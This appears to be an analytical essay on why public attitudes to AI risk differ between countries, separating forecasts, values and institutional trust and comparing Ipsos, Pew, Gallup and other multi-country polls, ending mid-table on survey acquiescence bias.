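# Forecasts, Values and Trust in Cross-National Disagreement about AI Risk

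## What people can disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

Public opinion about artificial intelligence differs a great deal from country to country. People in China, India and much of Southeast Asia and Latin America mostly expect AI to bring benefits, while people in Europe, North America and Australia worry more. Their worries range from lost jobs, fraud and surveillance to systems that escape human control, and "AI risk" usually refers to all of these. Pollsters have documented the pattern well, but the reasons for it are much less clear.

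In its 2026 AI Monitor, the polling company Ipsos asked people whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 85 percent said they do, compared with 38 percent in the United States (Malay Mail, 2026). It is hard to tell what a Chinese and an American respondent who give opposite answers disagree about. They might expect different AI systems, or the same systems with different consequences. They might agree on the consequences but differ on how good or bad they are, or have different opinions of the people in charge. They might even agree on all of this and just have different habits when answering surveys.

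Whether people disagree about forecasts, values or trust affects what could resolve the disagreement. Events will eventually settle a dispute about what AI can do, and a good study might settle it sooner. But no one will stop caring more about job security than about cheap goods because of a study. And if people disagree because Americans expect their regulators to do a bad job, telling Americans more about the technology probably won't help.

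### Four components

The overall verdict that Ipsos asks for is a net evaluation, and at least four things go into it.

A capability forecast is a belief about what AI will be able to do, and by when. A harm expectation is a belief about how likely a given harm is if AI reaches a given capability. Two people can both forecast that AI will soon drive trucks as well as humans do, yet disagree about whether truck drivers will end up unemployed. A value weight is how much a person cares about one outcome relative to another, regardless of how likely either is. Someone may feel sure that the drivers will lose their jobs and still think cheaper freight is worth it. Institutional trust is the belief that governments or companies will handle AI competently and fairly, for instance by retraining the drivers. Institutional trust is hard to measure because people often confuse it with approval of their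 government.

The American psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who studied disputes of this kind for much of his career, had a similar list. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) quotes a version in which people disagree about the facts, the future, values and what to do. Capability forecasts and harm expectations both concern the future. Trust is not a separate item on the list. It is arguably another forecast, about how institutions will behave, though few people are as dispassionate about it as they are about forecasts of technology.

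### Different routes to the same answer

A small model helps to keep the components apart. Suppose that AI either reaches some capability or does not, and that if it does, it may bring one benefit and one harm. A person's net evaluation V is then

V = c × (b·w_b − h·w_h)

where c is the chance that the capability arrives, b and h are the chances of the benefit and the harm given that it does, and w_b and w_h are the weights the person puts on each. Someone with a positive V thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Here are three imaginary respondents.

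| | c | b | w_b | h | w_h | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | +0.24 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 2.5 | −0.12 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.12 |

Ana's figure is 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.24. Ben agrees with all of Ana's predictions but minds the harm two and a half times as much. Carla has the same values as Ana but thinks the harm is much more likely. Ben and Carla both arrive at −0.12, so they would give the same answer to a one-question poll, and polling more people wouldn't help to distinguish their views. Only the products b·w_b and h·w_h enter the sum, so a change in the weight can cancel any change in a probability. To find out whether people in a country are mostly like Ben or mostly like Carla, a pollster has to ask separately how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

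Trust makes this harder. Suppose the harm has a 0.75 chance of happening if nobody does anything about it. Ana expects governments and companies to prevent 60 percent of it, which leaves 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Carla expects them to prevent none, which leaves 0.75. On this telling Ana and Carla agree about the technology and about what matters in life, and their whole quarrel is about institutions. It would not take much to win Carla over, since V turns positive as soon as she expects institutions to prevent more than a fifth of the harm. But a pollster who asks her only how likely the harm is will put her down as a pessimist about AI, when she is really a pessimist about the state. (Trust can work on the benefit side too. A person who expects companies to keep all the gains will have a low b.)

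Because c multiplies everything in the bracket, changing c alone can change the size of V but can't reverse its sign. If Ana decides that the capability has only a 0.1 chance of arriving, her V drops from 0.24 to 0.03, and she still says that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If Ben makes the same change, his V goes from −0.12 to −0.015, and he still says that they do not. So on this model, differences in capability forecasts could explain why some people feel more strongly about AI than others, but not why they take opposite sides.

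That conclusion holds only if everyone has the same kind of AI in mind, which seems unlikely. Suppose people think about two kinds, a useful tool that already exists and a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any human) that may or may not arrive. Let the tool have c = 1, b = 0.6 and h = 0.3, and let the superintelligence have b = 0.5 and h = 0.9, with all weights at 1. The tool contributes +0.3, and the superintelligence contributes −0.4 times the chance that it arrives. A person who puts that chance at 0.1 gets a total of +0.26, and a person who puts it at 0.9 gets −0.06. They agree about how dangerous each kind of AI would be and how much danger matters, but their totals have opposite signs because their capability forecasts differ. Ipsos asks about "products and services", which presumably steers most people toward the tool. We can't tell from this one question how many of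 them also think about the superintelligence, or whether that number differs between Shanghai and Chicago.

Survey respondents don't actually do this arithmetic, and the components influence one another in ways the formula leaves out. People who like a technology tend to rate its benefits high and its risks low, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic. People also tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their group's values, which is called cultural cognition, so a difference in w can lead to a difference in h. The formula is still useful for checking whether a given survey could, even in principle, distinguish one explanation from another.

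Agreement can mislead in the same way. Hammond and Mumpower used the term "false agreement" for cases where two people reach similar judgments by quite different rules because the clues they rely on happen to be correlated. Two countries could both score 70 percent for almost entirely different reasons.

Some disagreement does not come from any of the components. Dhami and Mumpower describe the standard experiment of Hammond's school, in which pairs of people who judged a problem by conflicting rules were asked to agree on joint answers to a series of cases and were given the correct answer after each one. The pairs gradually dropped their old rules and came to use similar ones, but they kept disagreeing because each person had become less consistent in applying the new rule. This inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the difference in rules did. The same thing can happen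 in arguments between individuals, but it is a poor explanation of the gap between countries, since random slips would pull both countries' figures toward 50 percent and would be unlikely to put one at 85 and the other at 38.

### The Denver bullets

The best-known attempt to separate the parts of such a dispute concerned ammunition. In 1974 the police in Denver, Colorado, decided to replace their round-nosed handgun bullets, which they thought had too little "stopping effectiveness" because a wounded person could keep firing back. The police chief recommended a hollow-point bullet, which he claimed flattened on impact and so would stop people better, penetrate less and ricochet less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were really outlawed dum-dum bullets and caused worse injuries. The opposition got as far as a draft law, which survives as the Denver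 Public Library's *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974).

In hearings and debates, everyone argued about which bullet to buy, and both sides looked for ballistics experts to support them. Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman, who published the case in *Science* in 1976, thought arguing over the bullet was the mistake. It left city politicians judging ballistics, which they knew nothing about, while ballistics experts were in effect making policy and doing it badly.

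So Hammond and Adelman split the job, as Dhami and Mumpower recount. They set aside which bullet anyone preferred and worked out from the policy makers what mattered in a bullet: stopping effectiveness, the chance of serious injury and the chance of harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each. Hammond and Adelman gave the three dimensions equal weight, combined the weights with the experts' ratings, and found a bullet that stopped people better than the one in use, was less likely to injure them seriously and was less of a threat to bystanders. The police and the city council accepted it, and the police put it into service.

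Equal weights are themselves a value judgment, and not an obviously right one. A city that cared mostly about the lives of its officers would have chosen different ones. The weights mattered little for the main decision, because the new bullet beat the old one on all three counts and any set of positive weights would have favored the switch. Denver was lucky that, once somebody had separated the questions, there was an option both camps could accept without giving up any values. AI may offer no such option. If the more useful systems are also the more dangerous ones, the decision depends on the weights, and separating fact from value will only show people more exactly where they disagree. Denver also had experts who could say how a bullet behaves, whereas nobody can rate the effects of AI in 2040 with that authority.

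Adelman later drew a general scheme from the case, in which a policy rests on value judgments about what ought to be, factual judgments about what is or will be, and evaluative judgments that combine the two into a decision. Under this scheme, policy makers should be responsible for the values and experts for the facts, and the two should be combined openly. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, an article in *Psychological Science*, argues the same point more broadly and attributes wasted knowledge and unnecessary dispute to the failure to separate fact from value. In these terms, the Ipsos question elicits only an evaluative judgment from the public, and people in Denver were arguing at roughly that level before Hammond and Adelman got involved.

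### Whether facts and values come apart at all

All of this assumes that h and w_h are distinct. Some philosophers deny this, or at least deny that anyone can separate the two cleanly.

Hilary Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, makes the point with the word "cruel". A historian who calls a king exceptionally cruel is describing him, but a parent who hears that a teacher is very cruel has also heard a criticism, and nobody can call someone "a very cruel person and a good man" without further explanation. Philosophers call such words thick ethical concepts because they describe and judge at the same time. Defenders of the fact-value distinction usually answer that we can separate a thick word into a neutral description and an attitude. Putnam replies, in a passage that the Mises Review quotes, that nobody can state the descriptive part of "cruel" without using that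 word or a synonym. Millgram, in *Thick Ethical Concepts and the Fact-Value Distinction*, also thinks that the distinction fails, but doubts that so much can follow from people's use of words like "cruel".

Whoever is right about "cruel", the vocabulary of AI surveys is thick in the same way. "Harm", "misuse", "safe" and "drawback" all carry a judgment. So does "risk" itself, on a view mentioned by MacGillivray (2019) that nobody can characterize a risk without implying that something valued is under threat. One respondent may count street cameras that recognize faces as a drawback of AI, while another counts them as a benefit because they catch thieves. If both are asked how likely AI is to cause harm in their city, they may give very different numbers while predicting exactly the same cameras. Their answers would seem to differ in h, but the real difference would be in the values that shaped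 what each counted as harm before estimating its likelihood.

Another objection concerns how sure a person has to be. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner observes that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of some poison, but we settle for less certainty about a batch of belt buckles. Rudner argues that scientists can't avoid this value judgment by reporting only a probability and letting others decide whether to accept the hypothesis, because reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which requires the same kind of judgment.

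Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, and Heather Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* describes a real case. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years, kept a control group, and then examined slides of the animals' livers for tumors. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups reexamined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer, because some slides are hard to classify. Leaning toward "no tumor" on those slides makes dioxin look safer and invites weak regulation, while leaning the other way invites needless regulation. One industry-sponsored reevaluation helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine. So values affected even the raw data. Douglas still treats evidence and values as different things, which become "inextricably intermixed" in our accounts of the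 world.

Rudner's argument is a strong objection to one common kind of survey question, which asks whether something is likely, yes or no. Suppose two people both put the chance of some AI disaster at 20 percent, and a pollster asks them whether it is likely. One says yes because she worries more about complacency, and the other says no because he worries more about false alarms. The pollster records a difference in harm expectation, although the two differ only in their values. The objection is much weaker if the pollster asks for a number from 0 to 100, because both people can then say 20. Rudner would still find a value judgment in settling on 20 rather than 25, but it is a small one compared with choosing between yes and no.

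Mazur, Marino and Becker (1981) give a similar reply to the whole objection in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*. They argue that the separation need not be total, and that it is enough to remove the blatant value judgments from the factual statements. Values that all sides share can stay in, and so can values too subtle to affect the decision. The number of cancers per year that a nuclear plant will cause is, for practical purposes, a factual question, but the number that people should accept in exchange for the electricity is a value judgment.

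Mazur tried this in the 1970s on a bitter dispute about high-voltage power lines in New York State, to test part of a proposed "science court" in which opposing experts would argue points of fact before scientifically trained judges. Mazur refereed between Marino and Becker, who thought the lines might be dangerous, and four experts who thought they were not. Marino and Becker's first list of alleged facts was close to useless. One item was that the lines' fields "can cause biological effects", which nobody could refute, and another was that no such effect "can be shown to be nonhazardous". After a round of criticism, they made a testable claim that people who had lived with the fields of a 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would differ from other people in growth, signs of stress, heart and nerve function, and behavior such as reaction time. They listed indicators for each. Two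 of the opposing experts found this specific enough to disagree with. A third still thought it almost impossible to judge and suggested improvements. One dispute disappeared during the exchange because Marino and Becker had credited an opponent with a view that the opponent did not hold.

The exercise then stalled. The experts had more or less agreed on what they disagreed about, but those who favored the lines declined to debate it, partly because they thought a public hearing would lend the other side credibility. Mazur and colleagues took this as a sign that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, and only secondarily about the science. The rewording had worked, though, and it is most of what a survey needs. The question "Do the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks?" leaves each respondent to decide what a drawback is, which AI to think about and how sure to be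 before answering. To tell Ana, Ben and Carla apart, a pollster would name an event, such as AI putting more than one worker in ten out of a job within ten years, and ask how likely it is, as a number. The pollster would then ask how much of the damage the government is likely to prevent, and how bad the rest would be.

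## What multi-country polls find

The 85 percent in China and 38 percent in the United States come from the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly poll that began in 2022. For the 2026 wave, Ipsos surveyed 23,532 adults under 75 in 32 countries between 20 March and 3 April. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) lists the regional divide first among its key findings.

Ipsos also asked about daily life, work, the economy and the environment. Here are some of its questions, with the component each mostly concerns.

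| What Ipsos asked about | Component | Some results from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI changing my daily life in the next 3–5 years | Capability forecast | 66% expect it, on average across 32 countries |
| AI replacing my current job in the next 5 years | Capability forecast and harm expectation together | Likely: China 52%, US 25% |
| AI's effect on the job market | Harm (or benefit) expectation | Better: South Korea 14% |
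| AI products make me excited | Benefits, both how likely and how much they matter | India 79%, South Korea 74%, Japan 47% |
| AI products make me nervous | Harms, both how likely and how much they matter | India 63%, Japan 31% |
| More benefits than drawbacks | Net evaluation | China 85%, US 38% |
| Benefits outweigh the environmental costs | Net evaluation for one named cost | 49% agree, 39% disagree, on average |

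None of these questions isolates a single component. Someone can believe that AI will soon be extremely capable and still expect little change in their own daily life. The question about replacement combines what AI can do with what an employer will choose to do, and an answer of "likely" doesn't show whether the worker would mind. Even the environmental question, which sets AI's benefits against a harm that Ipsos names, doesn't measure a value weight by itself. People in English-speaking countries and Western Europe are more likely to disagree with it, but they could do so because they care more about the environment, because they think AI uses more electricity and water, or because they expect less from AI.

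### Jobs, excitement and nerves

The publics that are more optimistic about AI also expect it to change more. Chinese respondents are about twice as likely as Americans to think that AI will take their own job within five years. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than 80 percent of respondents in China, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore in the 2025 wave expected AI to change their lives profoundly in the next three to five years. Their optimism therefore doesn't come from thinking that AI is mostly hype, at least for the kind of AI that people meet in products and at work.

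The Chinese answers have several possible explanations. If Chinese workers are as positive about AI as the Chinese public as a whole, then at least 37 percent of them believe both that AI will probably replace their job and that it has more benefits than drawbacks (the two shares, 85 and 52 percent, add up to 137, so the groups must overlap by at least 37). Perhaps these people expect to find better jobs, or expect the state to look after them. They may not like their jobs much, or they may care more about what they would get in return for losing them. The first two explanations are about forecasts and the last two are about values, and Ipsos's figures are consistent with all four.

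Americans show the opposite combination. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, they are among the most pessimistic of the 32 publics about the job market and the most likely to say that AI will make their country's economy worse, yet American workers are less likely than workers elsewhere to expect AI to replace them personally. Other rich countries have a similar split. In an August 2025 poll of nine Western countries, reported in YouGov's *English speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans*, between 45 and 66 percent of people in each country thought that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, while between 67 and 80 percent of workers were not worried about their current job. Americans seem to worry mainly about what AI will do to the country. Expected harm is therefore a plausible explanation for the American position, but Americans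 expect that harm to fall on other people, or on themselves at some later date.

People can be both excited and nervous about AI. In India, 79 percent say that AI products make them excited and 63 percent say that they make them nervous, so at least 42 percent must feel both. In Japan the figures are 47 and 31 percent, so at least 22 percent agreed with neither statement. Subtracting nervousness from excitement gives +16 for both countries, so this net score would treat a public with strong mixed feelings the same as one with few feelings about AI. The two feelings can also change separately. Stanford HAI notes that between 2024 and 2025 nervousness rose by 14 points in India, more than anywhere else, while excitement rose by 2. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements regardless of their content, could also explain the level of the Indian and Japanese figures. If Indian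 respondents agree more readily than Japanese respondents, India will score higher on both questions even if people in the two countries feel the same.

South Korea also shows that people can be excited about AI without expecting it to be good for jobs. Excitement there is at 74 percent, but only 14 percent expect a better job market. South Koreans evidently see something in AI other than employment that outweighs what they expect for workers. Stanford HAI writes that over 60 percent of South Koreans in a 2025 survey expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, but I would put little weight on this because the chart it cites plots answers to a different question, about whether to prioritize scientific progress or protect industries.

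The same combination appears outside South Korea. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran seven rounds of online deliberation in 2025 with more than 6,000 people from 70 countries. Its *How the World Lives with AI* reports that 55 percent expected AI to make good jobs harder to find, while 28 percent expected it to make them easier to find. Yet 53 percent thought AI would improve their community's well-being, and 23 percent thought it would make things worse.

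### Why Pew's ranking differs

The other big source is the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization. Its report *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) covers surveys in 25 countries, with 28,333 interviews outside the United States between January and April 2025 and a panel of 5,023 Americans in June. Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34 percent were mainly concerned, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were mainly excited. The table below shows results for ten of the countries, with the remaining share of respondents in the last column.

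| | More concerned | Equally | More excited | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 1% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 26% |
| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 16% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 20% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 1% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% | 1% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 46% | 13% | 2% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 5% |
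| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 2% |

As in the Ipsos poll, Americans are gloomy and South Koreans are not. But Indonesia, one of the most enthusiastic countries in the Ipsos data, has a smaller share of mainly excited people than Germany in this poll. Brazil is nearly as worried as the United States, and Italy (not in the table) is exactly as worried, at 50 percent. Excitement outweighs concern in only two of the 25 countries, Israel and South Korea.

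Much of the difference comes from how the question is asked. Ipsos lets people say they are both excited and nervous, and counts them under both headings. Pew asks people to choose between excitement and concern, and counts those who can't choose as "equally" excited and concerned. That category would include an Indian respondent who would tell Ipsos she is both excited and nervous, and probably also a Japanese respondent who is neither. Ipsos's high excitement in Asia is compatible with Pew's low excitement there, because a person can be very excited and just as concerned.

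About a quarter of Indians did not choose any of Pew's options, which is not surprising when only 14 percent had heard or read a lot about AI. If we leave out those who gave no answer, the mainly concerned share in India rises from 19 to 26 percent, close to Japan's 28. India ranks near the bottom of Pew's table for concern partly because many people there had no view to report.

The two organizations also reach different people. Ipsos interviews mostly online, while Pew interviewed people face-to-face in ten countries, including India, Indonesia, Brazil, Mexico and Nigeria, and mostly by phone in the richer ones. Heavy internet users like AI more, so the method can affect the results. In Greece, 20 percent of people who are online almost constantly are mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52 percent of everyone else, and the pattern is similar in many of the other countries. An online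 poll misses few people in Sweden, but in a poorer country it can miss the people most likely to be wary of AI or to have no opinion, and make the country look more enthusiastic than it is. Pew also did not survey China, Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, so its results exclude several of the most optimistic countries in Ipsos's polls.

Brazil's ranking varies widely between polls. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll by Public First, a British research firm, that asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil, while the United States and Canada were the least positive. Brazilians are therefore among the most optimistic respondents when asked about AI's effect on society, but among the most pessimistic when asked about AI in daily life. I don't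 know which result is closer to what Brazilians think, and both may well be accurate answers to different questions.

The American result is the most robust, because it appears in all these polls and has barely changed. Pew Research Center (2026) found 52 percent of Americans mainly concerned and 9 percent mainly excited in June 2026, compared with 51 and 11 percent in August 2024.

Countries with similar national totals can also differ widely by age group. Greece and the United States are close in Pew's ranking, with 47 and 50 percent mainly concerned. But in Greece the share is 18 percent among people under 35 and 59 percent among those aged 50 and over, while the American figures are 47 and 54. The age of a country's population does not by itself explain how worried its people are. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, but Japanese people in every age group worry less than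 Americans of the same age. In Japan, 14 percent of people under 35 are mainly concerned. The figure for those aged 50 and over is 38 percent, which is still well below that for young Americans.

### Catastrophic risk

None of the poll questions so far is about disaster. This is a large gap for people who study AI risk, because the superintelligence example in the previous section was the one case where a difference in capability forecasts could reverse a person's judgment of AI. To test whether that happens in practice, we would need to poll people in Jakarta and Chicago about the same catastrophe.

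Very few multi-country polls cover extreme AI risks. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of 1,785 poll questions from 50 countries, has 161 questions on people's general feelings about AI and 124 on its risks and benefits, with each set covering 37 countries. It has only 33 on extinction, catastrophe, superintelligence or loss of control, and the questions on each of these topics cover at most ten countries. Only three questions, all from one country, address how likely superintelligence or human-level AI is. Opinion research is also geographically uneven. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of this research, concentrates on North America and Europe, mainly the United States and Britain, and cautions against generalizing from them.

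YouGov's nine-country poll did ask about extinction, letting people pick the three most likely causes from a list. Between 9 and 16 percent in each country included robots or AI, far behind nuclear war at 53 to 65 percent. These answers show how people rank the causes, not how probable they think each one is. A person who thinks AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone will leave it out if three other causes seem more likely, while a person who finds the idea of extinction absurd may pick it to fill the third space. All nine countries are Western, so the poll can't measure the gap between Western and non-Western countries.

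In August 2024 The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, commissioned a survey of 10,659 people in a more suitable set of countries: the United States, South Africa, Brazil, India and Indonesia. The Elders' *Existential threats* reports that 60 percent called AI a significant threat, compared with 76 percent for climate change and 71 percent for pandemics. More people worried about job losses from automation (81 percent) and AI-driven cyberattacks (80 percent), so some of them must have taken "threat" to mean something bigger than those. The published summary pools the five countries' answers on AI, so it does not show whether Americans are less concerned than the others about AI, as they are about climate change.

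The same document mentions earlier research in which 79 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI development should pause. The Elders do not name the survey, so this is weak evidence. If the figure is even roughly right, many people in the most optimistic country in the Ipsos poll also want a pause, which would suggest that people can approve of today's AI products and still fear what comes next.

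Many of Public First's respondents raised the subject themselves, describing scenarios in which AI "takes control" as a major source of anxiety. Loss of human control was among the most common fears, along with job losses and misuse by bad actors. Zhang and Johnson don't break this down by country either. In 2017, the Global Challenges Foundation, which studies catastrophic risk, commissioned a poll of more than 8,000 people in eight countries, including China and India, about global risks. But most people had not used a chatbot at the time, and the result that made the news was about climate, as in CleanTechnica's *Global Attitudes To Climate Change Risks Show Increasing Concern* (2017).

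We can't yet say whether Asian optimists think catastrophe is less likely than Western pessimists do, think about it less often, or think it equally likely but still like the technology they use every day.

### The status quo, income and growth

Ipsos has suggested that the divide in its 2026 data arises because some publics are defending the status quo while others want change. People who already live comfortably have something to lose when a technology disrupts the economy, while those who don't yet may welcome the disruption. This would make the divide mostly a difference in values, with Europeans and Americans putting more weight on disruption. It would also explain why the Chinese workers who expect AI to take their jobs are cheerful about it.

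The United States doesn't easily fit the idea that attachment to the status quo makes people nervous about AI. Ipsos's American team attributes the country's pessimism to widespread distrust and the belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful". People who believe this seem unlikely to be attached to the status quo, though they could resent the system and still dread losing their place in it. But then both contentment and resentment predict pessimism, and the explanation can't be proved wrong until somebody measures attachment to the status quo separately and checks whether it goes with nervousness about AI.

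A simpler explanation is that poorer countries have more to gain from AI, since an AI tutor or doctor is worth more where human ones are scarce. Nicole Gillespie led a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows*, she gives a similar explanation, citing greater relative benefits and AI's role in economic development. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies are more likely to see the benefits as outweighing the risks, even after controlling for age and education. However, this survey was also conducted online, and controlling for education does not correct for the absence of people who are never online.

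A much larger poll suggests the opposite. In a 2021 poll for Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, Gallup asked 125,911 people in 121 countries whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022) reports more hope in rich regions than in poor ones. In Northern and Western Europe 48 percent said "mostly help" and 27 percent "mostly harm", while in Eastern Africa the figures were 22 and 51 percent. Latin America and Southern Asia leaned slightly toward harm. Finland, Sweden, Germany, Norway and Denmark were among the ten most hopeful countries, as were South Korea, Japan and China. These countries have some of the most comfortable status quos in the world, so the result counts against the status quo explanation as much as against the income explanation.

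Germans were hopeful in Gallup's 2021 poll but sceptical in Ipsos's. Differences in the questions and samples probably explain more of this than the release of ChatGPT in between, because Europeans in the Ipsos data have become more positive. On Stanford HAI's figures, the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose 12 points in Germany and 10 points in France between 2022 and 2025. Gallup asked about "machines or robots that can think and make decisions on their own", and its question concerned the country instead of the respondent and looked 20 years ahead. Gallup also reached people without internet access, who were much less hopeful (28 percent said "mostly help", against 44 percent of those with access). These people are numerous in the countries that look so keen in online polls. Including them can't explain all of the difference between the polls, because nearly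 all Germans are online and Germany's position changed too.

Income is also related to attitudes toward AI differently within countries than between them. Across the Ipsos countries, 70 percent of workers in high-income households say that AI has saved them time, compared with 54 percent in low-income households. The pattern is similar for knowledge of AI in Pew's data. In many countries, people who have heard a lot about AI are more excited than those who have heard a little (39 against 19 percent in South Korea), and people in rich countries have generally heard more. Yet 47 percent of Americans have heard a lot about AI and only 10 percent are mainly excited. It would be wrong to conclude from national averages alone that wealth or knowledge makes individuals dislike AI, since the relationship within countries runs the other way. This is a common error in ecological inference, which means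 drawing conclusions about individuals from country averages.

A third possible explanation is economic growth. People who have seen new technology arrive together with higher wages may expect AI to continue the trend, in which case their optimism would come from a forecast about benefits. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) found that the most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tended to be those that most expected AI to help their economies. That fits the explanation, but it is nearly circular, since someone who likes AI overall is likely to say that it will be good for the economy too. Actual growth is a better test, and the results are mixed. China and India fit the explanation. The United States has grown faster than most of Western Europe for years, but its public is gloomier. Only 25 to 28 percent of people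 in the four English-speaking countries in YouGov's poll expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49 percent in Spain and 42 percent in Denmark. Tanzania's economy was growing quickly before 2021, yet 62 percent of Tanzanians told Gallup that AI would mostly harm people there. Japan has barely grown in a generation, and its public shows little excitement about AI, as the explanation predicts, but also little nervousness. Growth may therefore help explain how much people hope for from AI, but not much about what they fear.

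Lloyd's Register Foundation proposed two other factors. The first is that countries that develop a technology expect to profit from it, while others only buy it. This fits the results in South Korea, Japan, China and Germany, but not in the United States, which leads the field and where 32 percent said "mostly help" and 34 percent "mostly harm". The Foundation attributes the American exception to the second factor, religion. Only 25 percent of Americans who called religion important in their daily lives thought AI would mostly help, compared with 43 percent of other Americans. The difference between religious and other people holds worldwide, even among those with internet access and higher education.

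In the poll, 58 percent of Americans called religion important, compared with 31 percent of people in Northern and Western Europe. If the United States had the European share of religious people, and each group of Americans kept its present views, the proportion saying "mostly help" would rise from 32 to about 37 percent. The Northern and Western European figure was 48 percent, so this change would close about 5 points of the 16-point gap. Secular Americans would still be less hopeful about AI than the average German.

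## Whether answers from different countries can be compared

Even if Indians and Japanese had the same beliefs about AI and cared about the same things, Ipsos could still find more excitement in India. It might have interviewed well-off city people there and a broader cross-section in Japan, or the word for "excited" might be milder in one language than in the other. Indians might also be readier to agree with a pollster's statements, whatever they say. These differences wouldn't be disagreements about AI, so we need to know how much of the measured gap between countries is real before attributing it to forecasts, values and trust.

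### Who answers

The Indian figures show the sampling problem most clearly. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,000 Indians online, all from "NCCS A", the top tier of a system that classifies households by the main earner's schooling and the goods they own. Ipsos calls them "affluent online consumers" and warns that their views reflect a more urban population than the country as a whole. In this group, 79 percent say that AI products make them excited, but we can't learn from that figure how Indians outside the group feel, such as farm laborers in Bihar.

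Weighting can't correct this, because a pollster who interviews too few poor people can count each of them several times, but Ipsos interviewed none. If the affluent group made up a fifth of Indian adults (an invented share), the true national figure could be anywhere from 16 percent, if nobody else was excited, to 96 percent, if everybody else was. Online panels in China also lean toward educated city dwellers, but a larger share of people are online there than in India, so the possible error is smaller.

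Comparing affluent urban Indians with affluent urban Americans would be fairer. It would probably narrow the gap, since richer and better-connected people within a country tend to like AI more.

### What people take "AI" to mean

Face-to-face polls reach people whom online panels miss, but many of those people know little about AI. In India, Poushter and colleagues found that 46 percent of adults had heard or read at least a little about AI, but 74 percent said whether it made them feel concerned, excited or both. At least 28 percent of Indian adults therefore reported a feeling about AI without having said they had heard of it, presumably in reaction to little more than the interviewer's words.

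Gallup ran into the same difficulty when it wrote questions for its 2026 World Poll, which covers more than 140 countries. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes trial interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Most took AI to mean chatbots and left out tools such as search and smart home devices, and some South Africans called all of it "ChatGPT". Defining AI as computers doing things that usually require human thinking confused people more than it helped. Gallup now defines AI by its common uses and by named tools, which vary by country. It also asks first whether people have heard of AI, and skips the attitude questions for those who haven't.

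Gallup's approach should produce better answers, but not fully comparable ones. If Gallup names a homework helper in one country and an image generator in another, respondents in the two countries will have different products in mind. Because Gallup also skips people who are unaware of AI, the Indian figures will describe a smaller and better-informed part of the public than the German ones.

Translation adds another difference. Pollsters traditionally check a translation by having a second translator translate it back into the original language. Talik, Talik and Grassini (2025) decided against this for the Polish version of the AIAS-4, a scale of four favorable statements about AI, because a literal translation can miss the meaning and still match the original when translated back. Instead, two people translated the statements independently and then agreed on the best version. Even so, the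 Polish version of the statement that AI technology is "positive for humanity" includes a second wording after a slash, which means "brings humanity benefits". A Pole who thinks that AI brings benefits and even larger harms could reasonably agree with the second wording but not the first.

### People who agree with everything

Some people may agree with survey statements whatever the statements say, out of politeness or because they have no firm view and agreeing is quickest. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) charts agreement with eight statements about AI, covering nervousness as well as excitement and trust. Agreement is very high in Indonesia and China and among the lowest in Japan. Some of that difference may reflect how readily people agree with survey statements in general, rather than their views on AI.

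The usual remedy is to word half the statements in favor of AI and half against it. The pollster can then reverse the scores on the second half, so that a person who agrees with everything ends up in the middle instead of among the enthusiasts. Ipsos's statements about excitement and nervousness are a rough pair of this kind. If everyone felt exactly one of the two and answered accordingly, the percentages agreeing with each would add up to 100. Here are the sums for six of the countries Ipsos polled in 2026.

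| | Excited + nervous | Difference from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 142 | +42 |
| Thailand | 138 | +38 |
| China | 123 | +23 |
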